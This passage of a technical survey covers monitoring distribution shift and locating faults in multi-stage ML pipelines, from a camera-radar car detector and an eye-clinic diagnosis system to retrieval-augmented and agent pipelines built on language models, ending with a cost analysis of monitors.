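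This method assumes that the versions disagree more when the model gets worse. That assumption fails if every version of the car's detector outlines only the lit part of a vehicle, because they will all produce the same wrong box.

Leest and colleagues recreate the shift in old labelled data. If the logs show that a database join now fails for half of the customers, they make it fail for half of the customers in the old data too. They then reweight these customers to match the current mix and score the model against the old labels. For the model that predicts departing customers, their estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.068 on average when some data was missing. Reweighting alone was off by 0.099, and assuming that nothing had changed was off by 0.112. The method assumes that the logs reveal the fault, and that customers who look alike in the unaffected data still behave alike. In a simulated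 twelve-week deployment, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of departing customers nearly doubled.

None of these assumptions can be checked fully without labels, but a few labels can make them unnecessary. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a small number of true labels with many from an automatic labeller, such as a larger model. In its simplest form, the estimate is

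risk = average loss on unlabelled data, using automatic labels
 + average of (true loss − loss using automatic labels) on labelled data.

The second line corrects the automatic labeller's bias, so a poor labeller makes the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong.

In one experiment, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step while the images became noisier. The risk passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method, which used both true and automatic labels, raised an alert at about step 760. A test on the true labels alone raised one at about step 800, and a label-free method raised none before the experiment ended. For a language model that answered questions, the risk passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alerts came at about step 500 with the combined method and 530 with true labels alone. Adding automatic labels thus shortened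 the delay by 20 per cent for the images and 12 per cent for the language model. The default limit on false alarms was high, at 25 per cent, and a stricter one would lengthen every delay.

### A labelled sample for the car

Suppose the operator tolerates wrong braking decisions at up to 3 per cent of sampled moments. After the alert, the operator samples one random moment from each of the fleet's next 200 trips, and a person draws the correct box around the nearest vehicle. The operator then calculates the distance from the box's height and uses it to determine the right decision. Drawing the boxes takes a little over three hours at a minute per image. The trips should come from after the alert because the ones that triggered it are an unusual selection.

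Finding 12 or more wrong decisions among the 200 is a sensible threshold for starting a repair. The chance of finding that many is at most 1.8 per cent if the true error rate is 3 per cent or less, but 98 per cent if the rate is 10 per cent, as in the earlier example of cancelling errors. If heavier traffic caused the alert and the car still brakes correctly, the sample will contain few errors or none.

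The choice of formula matters with so few labels. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, gives a margin of

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

for n labels. With 200 labels and δ = 2 per cent, the margin is 9.9 percentage points, so even 20 wrong decisions would not show that the error rate exceeds 3 per cent. The operator would need about 400 labels. The exact binomial calculation above does better because it uses the fact that errors are rare, and Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise recommend limits that adapt to the variance of the losses. An operator who wants to check the count after every label and stop early needs their sequential limits, since the binomial calculation is valid for only one look.

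The labels should be used to measure errors in the braking decision rather than in the distance class. In the first table of cancelling errors, 40 per cent of the readings were wrong, but only 10 per cent of the braking decisions were. The loss can also give a missed braking more weight than a needless one, as long as the loss has a maximum value.

The radar can serve as the automatic labeller. Suppose that, on the 200 labelled trips, the person finds 20 wrong decisions (10 per cent) and the radar indicates 23 (11.5 per cent). On another 4,000 trips from a larger fleet, the radar indicates an error rate of 12 per cent. The combined estimate is 12 + 10 − 11.5, or 10.5 per cent. If the radar's labels differ from the person's on only five of the 200 trips, this estimate is about as precise as one from 600 human labels. It remains valid even if the radar is the faulty component.

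### Matching the repair to the cause

If the shift does harm, the benefit of knowing its cause depends on how much better a targeted repair works than a general one. Hindy and colleagues measured this with the simulated taxiing aircraft by letting a monitor detect a shift, applying a repair and continuing for another 100 samples. The right repair was to replace the camera if it had degraded, or to retrain the model with extra weight on the most recent data if the airport was new. The "wrong repair" swapped the two, and generic retraining gave all data equal weight. The table lists the mean squared error of the estimated position and heading relative to the centreline, over 100 trials.

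| Shift | Before the shift | No repair | Generic retraining | Wrong repair | Right repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 0.17 | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.17 | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

For the noisy camera, the right repair was replacing the camera, which removed 99 per cent of the added error, compared with 47 per cent for generic retraining. For the new airport, the right repair removed 91 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for generic retraining. The camera result is almost guaranteed, because replacing a camera in a simulation presumably means removing the artificial noise. The airport result is better evidence, because the retrained model still had to learn the new runway.

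Retraining the model when the camera is at fault is a less serious mistake than replacing a camera that works. Replacing a healthy camera at the new airport achieved almost nothing. Retraining on recent images from a degraded camera at least helped the model handle noise, and it worked better than generic retraining. An operator who is unsure of the cause and can't inspect the camera therefore has some reason to retrain with extra weight on recent data.

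Hindy and colleagues also compared their monitors with a schedule of making every repair at fixed intervals, whether or not anything was wrong. Shifts occurred at random over 1,000 runs, and an unrepaired shift made the aircraft leave the runway within 45 runs.

| Average runs between shifts | Runs between maintenance | Error with monitors | Error with maintenance | Crashes with monitors | Crashes with maintenance |
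|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.259 | 0.301 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.281 | 0.248 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.377 | 0.378 | 0 | 3.5 |

Maintenance scheduled twice as often as the shifts gave a lower average error than the monitors, but the aircraft still crashed 3.8 times on average. A shift just after one maintenance date can cause a crash before the next date. In the earlier experiments, the monitors took 15 to 22 runs to detect similar shifts, well within the 45 available.

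The differences in error are less reliable than the differences in crashes. The maintenance interval does not affect the monitors, yet their error was 0.259 in one row and 0.281 in the next, with the same rate of shifts. Chance alone can therefore change these figures by about 0.02, so the difference in the last row is meaningless. With maintenance every 100 runs, a shift leads to a crash if it falls in the first 55 runs of an interval, so ten shifts should cause about 5.5 crashes, close to the reported 5.6. The same calculation gives only one crash for the second row and two for the third, but the paper reports more and does not explain why.

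### One retrained stage in an eye clinic

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that shows how much repairing a single stage can achieve. The AI company DeepMind built it with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. A segmentation network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of 15 classes, including tissue types, signs of disease and image artefacts. A diagnosis network uses this map to recommend how urgently the patient needs to see a specialist. On the scanner used for training, the system made the wrong recommendation for 55 of 997 patients (5.5 per cent), about the same error rate as the best specialists.

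On scans from another manufacturer's device, the error rate was 46.6 per cent. The segmentation network mistook the unfamiliar appearance of the tissue for additional layers of the retina. The researchers then retrained this network, adding 152 scans from the new device on which people had marked the tissue, and left the diagnosis network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4 per cent, or 4 of 116 patients. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 9 per cent, so the result does not show that the system was better on the new device than on the old one.

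For a third device, retraining with six hand-marked scans lowered the error rate on a set of 61 scans from 16.4 to 9.8 per cent. That is a drop from ten errors to six, which could be due to chance.

The repair took little work because the diagnosis network had already learned from 14,884 scans with confirmed referral decisions, and the researchers needed no more such scans. A single network that produced a recommendation directly from the scan did equally well on the original scanner, with an error rate of 5.5 per cent. But it had no tissue map that engineers could correct separately, so adapting it would probably have required new scans with known diagnoses.

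De Fauw and colleagues ran five copies of the segmentation network, and on the new device's scans the copies' intermediate maps differed strongly. Monitoring this disagreement could have revealed the problem before anyone knew the patients' diagnoses.

### When a better stage makes the system worse

The diagnosis network learned from the segmentation network's maps, including their mistakes. This is common in pipelines, and it makes repairing one stage risky, because a later stage may have learned to correct errors that the repair removes.

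Suppose the car's old detector always drew boxes 10 per cent too tall. A vehicle 30 metres away should have a box 50 pixels tall, but the detector drew one of 55. The distance estimator learned from these boxes that 55 pixels means 30 metres. A new detector correctly draws the box at 50 pixels, and the estimator now places the vehicle at 33 metres. If the car has to start braking at 30 metres, it now starts at about 27, so the more accurate detector has made the car more dangerous.

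The retinal system apparently avoided this problem. One likely reason is that its intermediate result has a fixed meaning. People had marked the same tissue types on scans from both devices, so the retrained network was trained to produce the same kind of map as before. The risk is greater when one stage passes a hidden layer to the next, because a hidden layer has no such fixed meaning.

The closest measured case of such a side effect is Leest and colleagues' simulated deployment, in which several data faults were active at once. In week 12, replacing outdated records of customer activity with current ones lowered the F1 score. The model's warnings became more precise, but it missed more of the customers who were about to leave. The size of a fault was also a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. In week 6, a join failed for many customers, but repairing it would have helped little.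 Correcting a change in how the system recorded payment types would have helped the most.

Leest and colleagues therefore estimate the gain from each repair before making it. They score the model on the recreated shift with all current faults present, score it again with one fault removed, and take the difference. The operator of the car can do the same by running labelled night and day trips through the whole chain, once with the old detector and once with the new one, and counting wrong braking decisions. The daytime trips are needed because a detector retrained for the dark may have become worse in daylight. If the new detector's boxes are better but the braking decisions are worse, the operator should retrain the estimator on the new boxes and release both together.

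### Fallback, the next trip and retraining

This kind of repair takes weeks, and the car needs to be safe in the meantime. Sinha and colleagues divide the response to unfamiliar data into three time scales: immediate decisions, whole episodes such as a trip, and the longer cycle of collecting data and retraining.

During a trip, the system needs a fallback that takes effect within a fraction of a second when an anomaly detector or a cross-check raises an alert. For example, if the camera and the radar give different distances to a vehicle, the car can use the shorter one. Sinha and colleagues warn that the fallback must not create new hazards. A delivery drone that can no longer rely on its camera should land, but not on a busy road. A car that braked at every false radar echo would risk being hit from behind, so engineers have to test the fallback as thoroughly as normal driving.

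**Between trips**, the operator can keep the system away from the conditions that cause errors. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that avoids aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data. If a faulty update caused the shift, the operator can restore the previous version before the next trip. If the boxes are too small at night, the operator can ban night driving or lower the speed. In the worst case described earlier, a vehicle at 30 metres appears to be at 50, so the car starts to brake at 60 per cent of the intended distance. Suppose the braking distance is set for 100 km/h, the car reacts in half a second and it slows by 7 metres per second every second. It can still stop in time at up to about 75 km/h, provided the policy keeps the braking distance meant for 100 km/h.

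**Over weeks**, engineers collect data and retrain. Sinha and colleagues say that adding all new trips to the training data may not be enough, because the model can still do badly in rare conditions. They describe a household robot trained for the best average over ten tasks, which may become worse at sweeping floors if that makes it better at loading dishwashers. A detector trained for the best average over all trips could likewise do badly at night, so engineers should give night images more weight and check the night error rate separately.

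A fleet records far more than its operator can store or label, but saving only the recordings of accidents would leave almost nothing to learn from. The most useful images to label are usually those on which the detector is least certain. For the car, the operator should also include night images on which the box and the radar disagree, because the detector can be confident about a box that is too small. The operator can use all these images for retraining, but estimating harm requires the random sample.

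## Monitoring pipelines built on language models

The car's stages always run in the same order and pass on boxes, classes and commands. A pipeline built on language models mostly passes on text, and its stages may run in a different order for every task. An operator can still compare new data with reference data, but must first turn the text into something countable. A stage may also change without anyone in the company changing it.

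### Two pipelines and their intermediate results

Retrieval-augmented generation systems index their documents before anyone asks a question. As *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) describes, software splits the documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors as an index. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the retriever returns the chunks with the closest vectors. Many systems then use a second model, called a reranker, to put the best of these chunks first. Finally, a language model writes an answer from the top few.

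An agent works in a loop. A language model makes a plan, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and decides what to do next. The loop ends with an action, such as sending an email or changing a customer's record.

| Stage | What to store |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Question as sent to the retriever, document names and versions, ranks, similarity scores |
| Reranking | New order and scores |
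| Answer generation | Full prompt, answer, cited passages |
| Planning | The plan and every revision of it |
| Tool call | Tool name, arguments, raw result, error status |
| Reading the result | What the agent concluded from it |
| Action | The action and the component that produced it |

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend logging most of the retrieval fields, along with a fingerprint of each passage that shows whether its text has changed. They propose the log for detecting attacks, but it also helps detect accidental changes.

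### What the earlier methods have to cope with

Replay is less conclusive here because language models usually generate text partly at random. Turning off the random sampling reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), a model that graded documents with sampling turned off gave the same verdict on identical prompts only 94 per cent of the time. So if a stage's old and new outputs agree in 94 per cent of cases, the stage may not have changed. The operator first has to run the old version twice on the same inputs to measure how much disagreement is normal.

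An agent's fifth step may be a search in one task and an email in the next, so the distribution of "step 5" means little. Comparing steps of the same type, such as searches, or summarizing each task in a few numbers works better. Steps within a task also depend on earlier ones, so a whole task counts as one observation, as a trip does for the car.

Suppliers update their models without notice, and this is the hardest change to deal with. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression and new hidden instructions among the possible changes. An update can also break the link between two stages. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) notes that an index built with one version of an embedding model silently gets worse when another version embeds the questions.

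There is little research on such changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether a validation stays valid over time.

### Distances between text embeddings

The most direct way to monitor text is to embed it and test the vectors. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose this for the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts. They average the vectors of a checked set of reference runs to get g, average those of the latest 100 runs to get p, and calculate

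D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖),

which is zero when both averages point in the same direction.

Their most useful result is that the alert threshold should be calibrated on samples of the same sizes as those the monitor compares. The monitor compares 500 reference runs with 100 other runs, so the sampling noise is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Repeatedly splitting the reference runs into two halves to see how large D gets by chance makes the threshold too low, because the noise between halves is proportional to only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In a simulation, the threshold from the split halves flagged about 90 per cent of the healthy agents in the most critical group, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the reference runs, with replacement, and calibrating on those corrects the problem.

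Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents, using random vectors in place of real text, and injected drift into seven of them. With the corrected thresholds, the monitor flagged all seven and none of the other ten. This shows that the calibration works, but not that the monitor would detect drift in real text, because the injected shift was large and the vectors were artificial. The lack of false alarms was also partly luck, since at the false alarm rates they chose, at least one of ten healthy agents would be flagged in about 45 per cent of such runs.

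An average can also hide a change. If half of an agent's tasks shift in one direction and half in the opposite one, g and p may stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy, the test described earlier that compares all pairs of observations, can detect such a change. Neither test can distinguish a harmful change from a new topic, since a week of questions about tax returns will also move the vectors. Two texts can also have similar vectors even if they contradict each other, for example about whether a contract allows cancellation.

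The operator has to keep the monitor's own embedding model fixed, because an update would make the stored vectors useless as a reference.

### Retrieval scores and tool calls

A retriever already computes a similarity score for the chunk that best matches each question. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on these scores takes very little compute and can reveal that users have begun to ask about things the documents don't cover.

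Similarity scores are weak evidence of whether the retrieved text is right. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treated similarity as the system's confidence and found that it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, because inaccurate documents scored about as high as accurate ones. An outdated version of a document is a typical case, because it shares most of its words with the current one. In a study cited in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), standard retrieval returned outdated facts 15 to 40 per cent of the time when the facts kept changing, which suggests the problem is common.

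Tool calls are the easiest agent data to collect. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes three measures: a chi-squared test on how often the agent uses each tool, the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of calls into another, and the divergence between old and new argument values. Error rates are also useful, because a tool often starts to return errors after its supplier renames a field. But a call with the wrong customer number can still succeed, leaving both tool frequencies and error rates unchanged.

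The test should use one number per task, such as the share of the task's calls that are searches, because a task counts as one observation. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls per task, and whether one call is a search has a correlation of 0.3 with whether another call in the same task is a search. A chi-squared test that treats each call as a separate observation would raise a false alarm in about 45 per cent of batches instead of the intended 5.

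### Test queries replayed every day

All of these monitors react to changes in what users ask. An operator can exclude that cause by sending the same questions through the pipeline every day. If the results change by more than normal random variation, something in the pipeline has changed, such as the documents, the tools or a supplier's model.

An operator who knows which document a retriever should return for each test question can compare results question by question, as *RAGFlip* (2026) does for retriever upgrades. Suppose an upgrade fixes retrieval for 22 of 200 test questions and breaks it for 24. The average falls by only one percentage point, which hides the worse results users now get on those 24 questions.

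Replaying prompts can also reveal an unannounced model update. Some suppliers return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. These numbers vary slightly from run to run, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), simple statistics on them can detect a change as small as a single step of further training. Only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned log probabilities. For the others, the operator has to compare the output texts, which takes more queries.

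Joshi and colleagues audit retrieval without knowing which documents should have been retrieved. Their program lists the topics that an answer covers, writes questions about topics that seem to be missing, and sends those questions to the same retriever. A model then judges whether the new documents add anything. Human annotators checked 180 documents that the model had accepted on two live systems, and agreed that 74 per cent contained information missing from the original answer.

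The method is better at finding gaps than at detecting that they have grown. For 94.5 per cent of the questions sampled from one of the live systems, the gap rate was already at its maximum, so it could not rise. The number of gaps can rise, but on a benchmark it differed between a weaker and a stronger retriever by only 1.5 times its normal run-to-run variation. Joshi and colleagues also recommend acting on a five-point drop in recall, the share of relevant documents found. Such a drop is well above the run-to-run variation of about 0.4 points, but measuring recall requires labelled questions after all.

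A fixed set of questions goes out of date. It doesn't cover topics that became popular after the operator wrote it, and the right answers change whenever the documents do. The operator has to add questions, correct the expected answers, and record a new reference after each change.

### A second model as grader

A language model can grade another stage's output, for example by judging whether a passage is relevant to the question, whether the passages support the answer, or whether a tool call fits the plan. This turns free text into a number that any of the earlier tests can use.

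Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe such a monitor at the retailer Target, which had run for more than six months. Every four hours, a model scores a sample of product recommendations from 1 to 10, and scores of 3 or less count as alerts. The monitor has exposed two confirmed defects. One was a calculation error that affected rarely bought products in a few categories, which made up too small a share of sales to show in overall click rates. In the other, the system filled up short lists with unsuitable products, such as an adult horror novel recommended to people looking at a children's board book. New algorithms reduced the share of low scores from 41.6 to 9.8 per cent in a comparison on 99 products.

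The grader makes many mistakes. On 419 recommendations that people had also judged, it flagged 58 per cent of the bad ones and 12 per cent of the acceptable ones. The task is partly subjective, since two human experts agreed in only 85 per cent of cases.

These errors make real changes look smaller. If the share of bad recommendations rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the share of alerts rises only from about 16 to 21 per cent. Target's system warns of an abrupt change when the share of alerts is 15 points above its seven-day average. With this grader, the share of bad recommendations would have to rise by about 32 points to trigger this warning. A second rule, based on the mean score, may react sooner. Nesen and colleagues chose both limits by judgement and have not yet measured the false alarm rate or the detection delay.

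The grader can itself change without notice, and graders are sensitive to details. When Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the instructions they had tuned for another model, its AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.528, hardly better than guessing. To detect such a change, the operator can regularly regrade a fixed set of stored outputs. Together with the replayed queries, this helps to identify the cause when the grades of live answers fall:

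| Grades of stored outputs | Grades of new answers to test queries | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Users ask different questions |
| Same | Lower | The pipeline has changed |
| Lower | Lower | The grader has changed, and perhaps the pipeline too |

### A bad index update behind fluent answers

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) replaced retrieved chunks with random ones to test how retrieval errors affect answers. When the share of replaced chunks rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the retriever's hit rate fell from 0.711 to 0.561 and the F1 score of the answers fell from 0.548 to 0.442. Both fell by about a fifth, but an operator without labels may not notice such a decline.

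Suppose a company has an assistant that answers employees' questions about internal rules. On Monday night, the job that updates the index fails to read a new file format, so for many rules the index now contains only last year's version. An employee asks how many days of leave can be carried over to next year. The retriever finds the old rule, and the assistant replies clearly, with a citation, that the limit is ten days, although it has been five since January.

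| Quantity | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity score of the best chunk | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Answers that cite a source | 99% | 99% |
| Answers graded as supported by the passages | 96% | 96% |
| Retrieved passages from the current version of a document | 98% | 84% |
| Test questions that find the right document | 180 of 200 | 154 of 200 |

The first three rows barely change. The old rule is as similar to the question as the new one is, and the answer is faithful to the passage it cites. A grader that receives only the question, the passages and the answer cannot detect that the passage is out of date.

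The problem shows up in Tuesday morning's test. Retrieval no longer finds the right document for 30 of the 200 questions, and now finds it for 4 that failed before. If the update had made retrieval neither better nor worse, losses and gains would be equally likely, and the chance of at least 30 losses among 34 changes would be about 3 in a million. An operator who accepts a 1 per cent chance of any false alarm in five years of daily tests can allow a chance of about 5.5 in a million on each test, so this result triggers an alert. The calculation assumes that the questions change independently, so they should concern different documents. If 30 questions depended on one document, deleting that document would trigger the alert.

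To find the cause, the engineer puts back one old part at a time. With Sunday's index and everything else as it is on Tuesday, the retriever finds the right document for 181 questions, so the retriever still works and the index is at fault. The engineer then checks the answers, of which 172 of the 200 were right before the update and 171 are right with Sunday's index. Random variation in wording can explain that difference, so the language model has probably not changed. The company can use Sunday's index until the job is repaired, but it will lack two days of new documents.

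### Finding the failing step in an agent's trace

Putting back one old part of an agent is harder, because a different result at one step can change all the later steps. Researchers have therefore tried to find the fault by reading the trace, the record of everything the agent did. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one component retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appears at step 19. The annotators placed the error at step 16.

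Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task as finding the step with the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts spent 84 hours labelling them. Language models then searched for the same steps by reading the whole trace at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake.

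Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* with 220 new failures and much fuller records. These included each component's input as well as its output, along with the system's configuration. In one variant, the program searching for the fault could also rerun the system from a suspected step.

| Study | Information available | Right component | Right step |
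|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each | Outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full trace and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Storing the inputs and the configuration nearly doubled the share of steps found. The gain from reruns was only about seven traces. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the model was also given the correct final answer, which an operator usually doesn't have. Without that answer, the model found the right step in 26.1 per cent of cases when it had the full trace. The models they name, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

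A better model can't recover information that the log leaves out. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 artificial traces, 216 of them with a fault. In each faulty trace, one component picks a reference to the wrong record, and a later step uses that reference to update the record. Given all the fields, five language models identified the step where the mistake was made in between 34 per cent of cases, for the worst model, and 97 per cent, for the best. Given only the fields that fit two common logging standards, they still detected nearly every failure but identified that step in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. The most important field was the one that recorded the component's choice. The faults were all of one kind, so the exact figures won't apply to real agents, but an operator should check that the log contains the agent's decisions as well as its tool calls and error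 codes.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs, most of them from the collection by Zhang and colleagues, to find where faults begin. Half of the faults began in the first 18 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of these no agent acted on it. These figures are rough because a language model did the annotation, but they suggest that grading early steps is worthwhile and that the grader should check whether the agent has ignored a tool result.

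They also found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the supplier's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A simple text search was enough to find this fault, without a model's judgement. The human labellers had missed it, and for most of these runs they blamed a different agent. Some of the accuracy figures in the table therefore measure agreement with doubtful labels. A monitor should count supplier errors separately.

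Even a plausible explanation from a trace is only a hypothesis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a transcript alone doesn't show whether an event caused a failure or merely preceded it. They recommend restoring the system to the moment before the suspected mistake, changing only the mistake, and letting the system continue.

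This works only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using a fixed program instead of a language model, with tools that failed at random. When tools failed 20 per cent of the time, the restored copies diverged from the original run in 20 of 24 cases, although the copies always agreed with each other. The saved state had omitted the random number generator's position, and including it removed every difference. An operator should therefore first restore a run without changing anything and compare it with the original. Exact agreement may be impossible with a supplier's model, in which case the operator has to compare success rates over many reruns.

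To find the source of a shift, the operator only needs to know whether one component now causes a larger share of failures, not the correct explanation for each failure. Suppose an agent has five components, and the model that reads the traces names the right one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. If the search tool's true share of failures rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the share blamed on it rises from 20 to 35 per cent. With 200 failed tasks before the alert and 200 after it, a rise this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. As with the confusion matrix in black box shift detection, this works only if the model makes the same kinds of mistake in both periods, so the operator should use the same version to read the old and new traces.

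## What monitoring every stage costs

Running one more statistical test usually takes very few resources. The larger burden is the time staff spend on alerts and the work of updating each monitor as the system changes.

### Computing and training

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) timed five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendations of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. The researchers divided the new data into 50 parts, added artificial shifts in eight ways and ran every test on every part. The exact version of maximum mean discrepancy took about 36 seconds per check, even though it used only 3,000 rows from each part. An approximation that used all the rows took 2.7 seconds, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column took less than a tenth of a second. All 2,000 checks took 5.1 hours on a cloud cluster.

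The tests that took the least and the most computation were both useless. The exact test raised false alarms on 98 per cent of the parts without a shift, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised them on all of those parts. The approximation raised false alarms on 3 per cent of the parts without a shift and detected 80 per cent of the parts with a large shift.

Monitors that train a model take longer to run than those that don't. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) timed several detectors on two sets of wireless network data. Those that trained a model took between 8.7 and 18.5 seconds, and the simpler ones took at most 5.4. Recency tests are among the slower monitors because they need a separate classifier for each stage. Hindy and colleagues used a small network for each stage, but the one for brightness took 100,352 numbers per image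 as input. Most operators can still spare a few seconds of training per trip.

The choice of software can affect running time more than the choice of test. In one of the two use cases in *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024), the slowest of three tools took about 180 times as long as the fastest.

Monitoring can also save computing if the operator uses it to decide when to retrain. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) projects the yearly bill for a model that forecasts the workload of 10,000 machines. The bill is $289 if the model never updates, $412 if it updates after alerts and $1,165 if it updates at every step. The dollar amounts don't follow from the computing speed that the paper assumes, so only the ratios are informative. The ratios depend on the assumptions that an update takes three times as much computing as a forecast and that alerts occur at 14 per cent of steps.

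### Storing intermediate results

If n monitors each store W reference observations and W new ones, with d numbers per observation, they need memory for about 2nWd numbers, according to *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026). The number of monitors rarely causes memory problems because n is small, but d can be very large.

In the aircraft simulations by Hindy and colleagues, an uncompressed camera image takes up 216 kilobytes. The hidden-layer output for the brightness monitor takes up about 401 kilobytes at four bytes per number, almost twice as much. If the car recorded a hidden layer of this size ten times a second, an hour of driving would take up 14 gigabytes. Recording a list of 20 boxes with six numbers each would take up only 17 megabytes. A monitor that uses one random moment per trip needs very little of this data, but an engineer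 investigating a failure may want the whole trip.

Shankar and Parameswaran report that a startup where one of them worked had to purge its logs every few months. They suggest keeping fixed-size random samples, or storing histograms instead of the data. Histograms are enough for many tests, but the operator can't replay them through an old version of a stage.

Intermediate results can also contain private data. Camera images show faces and number plates, and the prompts in a language model pipeline contain whatever users typed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, ten of which mention privacy or data governance as an obstacle. For example, sending data to an outside monitoring service may break a company's own privacy rules. Some tools offer access controls and audit logs, but detecting shifts without exposing individual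 records is an open problem.

The car's operator can keep box lists for years, since they show no faces or license plates, and delete most images after a few weeks. If the operator blurs the faces in the remaining images, running the detector on them again may give different boxes.

### Renewing the reference data

When engineers retrain the car's detector, its boxes change, and the distance readings and brake commands may change too. The reference data for all three are then out of date. In a chain of K stages, an update to stage k affects the outputs of K − k + 1 stages. If engineers update each of the car's three stages separately four times a year, the operator has to replace 4 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 24 sets of reference data a year. Releasing the updates together reduces this to 12.

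The quickest method is to run stored inputs through the new version. This preserves the original mix of seasons and weather, but it requires the raw images. The results are also slightly inaccurate for a car, because if the new detector had made the car brake earlier, the car would have recorded different images.

The alternative is to collect new trips. A car making three trips a day would need seven months to collect 639 trips, the number of reference runs in the aircraft experiment by Luo and colleagues. A fleet of 100 cars would need about two days, but the weather may not change in that time.

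Each renewal also restarts the monitor, giving it another chance to raise a false alarm. The permitted false alarm probability therefore has to be split across the restarts, just as it is across several monitors. With 20 updates in five years, each restart would get a twentieth of it.

### An alert budget

Naveed and colleagues found that detection and alerting are mostly automatic, but people still do much of the investigating. Shankar and Parameswaran describe teams that spend months or years adjusting their checks. These teams turn strict checks into warnings after the checks reject good predictions, then make them strict again after a missed bug.

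The following example shows how to decide whether another monitor is worth this work. All the inputs are assumptions, and an operator should replace them with figures from their own records.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Monitors in use | 4 |
| False alarms | 0.5 per monitor per month |
| Alerts about harmless shifts | 1.5 per monitor per month |
| Time per investigation | 90 minutes |
| Upkeep, including new reference data | 3 hours per monitor per month |
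| Staff cost | $100 an hour |
| Computing and storage | $800 per monitor per year |
| Harm prevented by detecting a harmful shift | $40,000 |

Together, the four monitors raise two false alarms and six alerts about harmless shifts each month, which take 12 hours to investigate. Each monitor therefore takes 36 hours of investigation a year, plus 36 hours of upkeep. With computing and storage, each monitor costs $8,000 a year.

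A further monitor is worth having if

(harmful shifts per year that only it detects) × (harm prevented per shift) > (its yearly cost).

Here, it has to detect at least 0.2 additional harmful shifts a year, or one every five years. Monitors in a pipeline overlap, so each new one tends to add less than the one before. The second column of this table is also an assumption:

| Monitor | Harmful shifts per year that earlier monitors miss | Harm prevented | Cost |
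|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | $120,000 | $8,000 |
| Second | 1.5 | $60,000 | $8,000 |
| Third | 0.7 | $28,000 | $8,000 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Fifth | 0.1 | $4,000 | $8,000 |

The fifth monitor costs twice as much as it saves. Even if each investigation were cut to 30 minutes, the monitor would cost $5,600, which is still more than it saves. It would be worth adding if a harmful shift cost $100,000 instead of $40,000.

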